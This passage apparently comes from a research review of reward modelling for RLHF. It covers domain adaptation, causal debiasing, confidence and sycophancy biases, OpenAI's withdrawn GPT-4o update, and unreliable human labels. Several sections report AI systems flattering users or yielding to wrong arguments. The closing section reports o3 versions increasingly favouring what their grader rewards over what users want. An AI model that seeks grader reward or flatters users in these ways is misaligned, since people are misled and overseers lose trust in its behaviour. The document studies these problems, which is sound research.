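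*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) addresses the case where people have judged answers in one domain, such as English, but not in another, such as Korean. Its method, DIAL, trains a reward model on the judged comparisons while also training it to bring the two domains closer together in its internal representation. A second network measures how far apart they are using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

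Wu and Choudhury prove that

error in the new domain ≤ error in the judged domain + (K/2) · distance between the domains

where K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change. The bound assumes that the same true reward function applies in both domains. They tested DIAL in four settings with a 2-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with essay grades.

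| Judged domain → new domain | Judged data only | DIAL | Trained on judgements from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the translation test, DIAL did about as well as a reward model trained on judgements in the new language. On essays, it closed only a small part of the gap. A simpler method that also trained the model to generate the preferred answers did slightly better there, with a score of 0.562.

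DIAL finds features that look alike in both domains. It cannot check whether they have the same relation to approval, because it has no judgements from the new domain. If long answers win more often in English and the Korean translations are also long, length helps to fit the English comparisons and does not help to distinguish the two domains, so nothing in DIAL's training removes it. IRM could discard length if its relation to approval differed between the languages, but it would need judgements in both.

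### Separating causes from correlates inside a reward model

Some methods try to separate causal from spurious features within a single dataset. The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, called CausalRM, starts from the language model's internal representation h of a prompt and answer. It encodes h as two shorter lists of numbers, z_c for causal factors and z_n for non-causal ones. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in z_c. The training loss is

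L_choice + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ KL_n + λ₃ ‖h − ĥ‖² − λ₄ L_adversary

L_choice is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. KL_c and KL_n measure how far the encodings z_c and z_n are from a standard normal distribution, and penalising them limits how much information the encodings can carry. The fourth term is a decoder's error in reconstructing h from both encodings, and it trains the encoder to preserve information. L_adversary is the loss of an adversary, a second network that predicts people's choices from z_n. The adversary is trained to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it, which removes information about the choices from z_n.

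The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on mathematics and dialogue, then used them to train policies. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two alternatives: GoalRM, which adds an objective that pulls the representations of good and bad answers apart, and InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation without dividing it. In one test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning dialogue answers and 20% of the losing ones in the training data, but to 30% of both in the test data.

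| | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, mathematics | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Reward model accuracy, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Reward model accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Reward model accuracy, unfamiliar dialogue | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Policy's correct answers, mathematics | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
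| Policy's correct answers, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy lost to the planted phrase, dialogue | 11.4 points | 8.9 points | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |

CausalRM did best in every row, although GoalRM's policies came within 1.5 points of it. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy to the standard one in 54.8% of cases and the standard one in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with the length of winning mathematics answers, while the other reward models gave lower scores to longer ones.

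However, the training loss does not explain how CausalRM can tell a cause from a correlate. In the bullet-point example, bullet points predict the winner in the pooled data better than correctness does. L_choice therefore draws this spurious feature into z_c, which determines the reward, and the adversary reinforces this by driving it out of z_n. The same applies to the planted phrase. Its effect may have been small because of the limit on information, since InfoRM has a similar limit and also lost less accuracy than the standard model. CausalRM seems useful for regularising a reward model, but without environments or interventions its loss cannot identify causes in general.

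Other methods require developers to name the spurious feature. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, a model can recover all the hidden factors that are statistically independent of a named attribute, such as length. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." as a sign of a correct answer, then varied how reliably it indicated one in testing. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for a method that Chaoqi Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Wang's method adds a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, to make the distributions of the reward model's outputs or representations more similar across values of the named feature.

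Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several named features at once. Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of that name), discounts the winner's lead according to how similar the two answers are on these features. It also penalises any correlation between the features and the reward. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 87.0% for the best alternative of the same size, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The extracted features also included creativity and helpfulness, which people presumably do value.

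Removing a correlation is different from removing an effect. In the earlier example of careful and hasty writers, length has no effect on approval, but careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers. A perfect reward model would score only correctness, yet its scores would have a correlation of 0.37 with length. Forcing this correlation to zero would mean penalising long answers or giving too little credit for correctness. The guarantee that Ng and colleagues prove does not cover correctness in this example, because correctness is not independent of length.

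### Where do environments come from?

Preference datasets rarely come divided into suitable environments. The environments need to differ in how strongly a correlate accompanies approval, but not in what people respond to. Each of the obvious ways to divide a dataset has a drawback.

| Divide the comparisons by | What may change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The language model that wrote the answers | How often a style accompanies good content | Related models may share the same habits |
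| The topic or type of task | How often a format accompanies good content | People may want different lengths or formats for different tasks |
| The judge | Which features accompany approval | Tastes differ, so real causes may look unstable |
| The stage of policy training | How well features that the policy exploits predict approval | People must judge new answers at each stage |

Developers should not divide the data by which answer won. Suppose one group contained the comparisons that the answer with bullet points won, and another contained those it lost. Bullet points would always predict the winner in the first group and the loser in the second, so they would look spurious even if people did prefer them.

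Dividing the data by stage of training seems the most promising option for reward hacking, because the policy's outputs show which features it can produce without the substance. In the bullet-point example, even a modest number of judgements after optimisation would show that the weight on bullet points had reversed. Developers could also create an environment by asking a language model for a batch of answers with fewer lists. This is an intervention, but it can be cruder than an edit because the new answers don't have to match the old ones in every other respect.

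Ng and colleagues also analyse how differences between judges could help when nobody can name the spurious features. They assume that each judge's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. If one judge responds to correctness and lists, and another responds to correctness and warmth, the factor they share is correctness. With enough variety among the judges, it is possible to recover the shared factors. This requires every judge to respond to every genuine factor, so a single judge who cannot tell whether code works could remove correctness from the shared factors. It also requires that no spurious factor influences all the judges. The experiments tested only the version with a named attribute.

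A method that keeps the relations that hold in every dataset can't distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a genuine factor. If every judge prefers a confident tone, confidence will predict approval in every dataset, and the method will keep it. The method will also keep answer length, even if length influences none of the judges, when every dataset contains answers from language models that write more when they are right. Experiments that changed length and tone separately would show that confidence causes approval and length does not.

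## Do people value whatever causes their approval?

Suppose an experimenter rewrites answers to sound more confident, changes nothing else, and finds that people choose the confident versions more often. Confidence is then a cause of approval, and a reward model that scores confident answers higher correctly reflects how people choose. Its scores may still not reflect what people value, meaning what they would want by their own standards if they knew the facts, since few people want a wrong answer to sound certain.

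Suppose, for example, that people's choices follow a score that gives an answer 2 points for being correct and 1 for being confident. A chatbot answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and users ask equal numbers of each. They act on confident answers and ignore hedged ones. Acting on a correct answer is worth 1 to them, and acting on a wrong one is worth −3.

| Policy | Average score | Average benefit to users |
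|---|---|---|
| Hedge every answer | 1.35 | 0 |
| Sound confident on easy questions only | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Sound confident on every question | 2.35 | −0.30 |

A reward model with weights of 2 and 1 predicts approval perfectly, yet the policy with the highest score is the only one that leaves users worse off than they would be without a chatbot. No experiment that measures only approval could reveal this harm. Researchers need a second measurement to compare with approval, such as a fact-check or a record of what people do next.

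### Confidence and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, and another marked specific errors. The researchers then carefully fact-checked a subset of 300 answers themselves.

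The crowd workers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but they missed more in assertive ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. They rated cautious answers lowest for quality and assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones.

The instructions produced new answers instead of precise edits, so the answers differed in more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of errors. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but this is weaker evidence because a good answer may seem more assertive.

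Overall impressions also seem to affect judgements of fact. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Agreement with the user

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites Sharma et al. (2023) as evidence that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. More recent experiments have varied agreement directly.

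The largest experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of the three, people imagined being in a conflict taken from an online forum, whose members had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement on seven-point scales.

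| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the endorsing replies more and were more willing to return for advice. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

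A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to repair the relationship, so friendliness does not explain these results. But the experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Without one, the results may reflect that people dislike disapproval more than they like agreement.

The evidence that endorsement harmed people is strongest for the imagined conflicts, which had an outside verdict on who was at fault. Nobody established fault in the real conflicts, and sometimes a person is right not to apologise. The setting probably matters too. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where users had stated opinions, people chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time.

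Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one language model. Three had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time. They differed when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the version with no special instructions with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

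The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version 3.66 for respect on average and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. However, more agreement does not always bring more approval, since people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users often.

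In a second study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

The discussions were about matters of opinion, and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so these results do not show that people preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the tone in which the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, a developer who chose between the four versions by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

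### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

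OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but the account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

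Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

An A/B test is an intervention, since the company chooses which model each user gets. The tests seem to have correctly predicted that users would approve of the update at first. Neither they nor any other test the company required before deployment measured sycophancy.

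### Are recorded choices preferences at all?

People approve of things they may not value, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some recorded judgements do not reflect any preference at all. People may have no opinion and answer only because someone asked, form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or misunderstand the task.

The researchers looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to a lack of any opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

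In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ratings of two prompts that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. A careful experiment would correctly identify wording as a cause of that judgement, but nobody would want a reward model to learn that effect.

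The inconsistency was not random, since the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Averaging more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove this effect. With only a few annotators per prompt, as is common in practice, removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Consistent annotators can still be wrong. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent. People who usually give high ratings also have less room to vary, which may account for part of the relationship. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They also note that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, if each sticks to one interpretation.

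Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two chatbot answers and then explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

In one trial, a person chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the answer the person had rejected, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised that answer for being specific and accurate.

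People made their original choices before the swap, so the experiment does not show that those choices were arbitrary. The page also showed only one answer, and some people may have forgotten the other or trusted the page. Still, the results suggest that many people had no strong attachment to their choice.

Wu also looked at whether developers would notice unreliable labels. With 10% of the training labels reversed at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average difference between the winner's and loser's scores, while a larger model's difference halved at about 33%. Errors did far more damage in the closest comparisons, where people are probably least sure of their choice.

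The correlation between the small model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were reversed, which left them with no information. Unreliable judgements may therefore make a reward model rely more on length, even if the judges ignore it.

People's choices can also depend on their beliefs about the system they are helping to train. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of videos. The car drove legally in both, but in one it drove faster and with less margin for error.

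People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only choices they were extremely confident about.

This behaviour is reasonable, because a bad driver should leave more room for error. But if someone chooses the slower video because the car seems unreliable, a reward model trained on that choice may learn that they like slow driving, which the choice does not show.

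### Deciding which features should count

Developers can decide for themselves that some causes of approval should earn no reward. CROME does this by having a language model list the attributes that should determine which answer is better. Most people would probably accept such a decision about flattery or invented facts.

The decision has to affect training or testing, though. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and would block releases over concerns about behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good.

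It can also be hard to say what should count. In the chatbot example, giving no credit for confidence makes the weights 2 and 0, and all three policies score 1.35. Penalising confidence would favour the policy that hedges everything. To favour the most useful policy, the reward must add points for confidence in correct answers and subtract points for confidence in wrong ones, which requires knowing which answers are correct. The same applies to agreement. When Fein and colleagues removed one reward model's tendency to agree with users, it also stopped following users who were right.

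Developers may also lose users' approval when they prioritize accuracy. Naveed and Fain instructed their objective version to put accuracy first and remain respectful, and users still rated it lower. A company that judges its products by user ratings would have a reason to reverse a decision to prioritize accuracy.

### Asking people for their reasons

ReCouPLe and similar methods use people's stated reasons to work out which features caused a choice. The experiment with swapped answers casts doubt on this, because people readily explained choices they had not made. When they missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as usual and took about as much time to write. Some explanations drew on the answer on the page, some on the answer the person had chosen, and others were too vague to match to either.

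Another reason for doubt is Cheng and colleagues' finding that people often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A method that accepted these descriptions would attribute people's approval to objectivity, even though the reply had won it by agreeing with them.

Stated reasons may be more useful as evidence of people's standards. The person who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer for its accuracy presumably wanted an accurate answer but did not check whether this one was. Developers could use such reasons to decide which qualities to reward, then measure those qualities in another way.

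### Informing the judge

Another approach is to give people better information before they choose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current policy does. They prove, for a simple case with noise-free choices, that if a judge misestimates the long-run value of one action by δ, the policy's expected return falls by at most

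δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point could cost up to 10.

They also simulated an agent that had to pass near a cliff and sometimes moved at random. Simulated judges who knew how often it moved at random produced the best policy at three of the four noise levels. At the highest noise level, the average return was −7.36 when the judges knew the true rate and −8.45 when they assumed the agent never moved at random.

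A developer could use the same technique to manipulate people by showing only the agent's successes to get more favourable choices. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing a representative sample of the agent's behaviour.

For text, the most useful information is often whether an answer is true. Hosking and colleagues showed by fact-checking that careful readers can find errors that crowd workers miss, but did not test whether telling the workers about those errors would change their quality ratings. Other information may make little difference. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it, but the reply affected their view of the conflict about as much either way.

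Replacing people with language models does not avoid the problem either. Wu tested fifteen models as judges. When the experimenter calmly told them they had made a choice they hadn't made, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But when the experimenter openly pressed them to change their real choice, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

### Asking a clearer question

Asking people which option they prefer leaves them to decide what to compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could get people to apply a particular standard. People compared short routes in a delivery game in which each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

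Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One route takes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for −2 points so far. The other takes three moves towards the goal, for −3. The first route is better if people count only the points so far. But it leaves the vehicle eight moves from the goal, so the vehicle can finish with at most 40 points, compared with 45 on the second. The second route is better if people judge the quality of the decisions. Most reward-learning methods assume that people count the points so far.

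The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards one of these standards. They steered people by displaying the relevant number, training them to calculate it, or changing the question, for example by asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

| Change | Standard | People per group | Choices closer to the standard? | Better learned reward? |
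|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Points so far | 39 to 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number displayed | Quality of decisions | 42 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points so far | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Quality of decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points so far | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
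| New question | Quality of decisions | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, without a significance test. Training people to judge decisions may have failed to carry over to a new game because the calculation was tiring. People in the control group were also already fairly close to this standard. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one new question significantly shifted choices towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

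These experiments show that people can learn to apply a chosen standard, at least when researchers have told them exactly what every outcome is worth. They do not show which standard best reflects what people value outside a game. Asking a clear question also does not ensure accurate judgements when people cannot easily tell the answer. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each response contained factual errors, and an assertive tone still influenced their judgements.

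### When a policy seeks approval itself

Even if the reward model captured what people value, the policy might learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users or developers who wanted the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then measured how much more often each copy used the style its grader supposedly rewarded. Among successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, later versions favoured the style the grader rewarded more strongly. In two tests of honesty, learning that the grader rewarded honesty, rather than completing the task by any means, also changed a late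 version's behaviour much more than an early one's.
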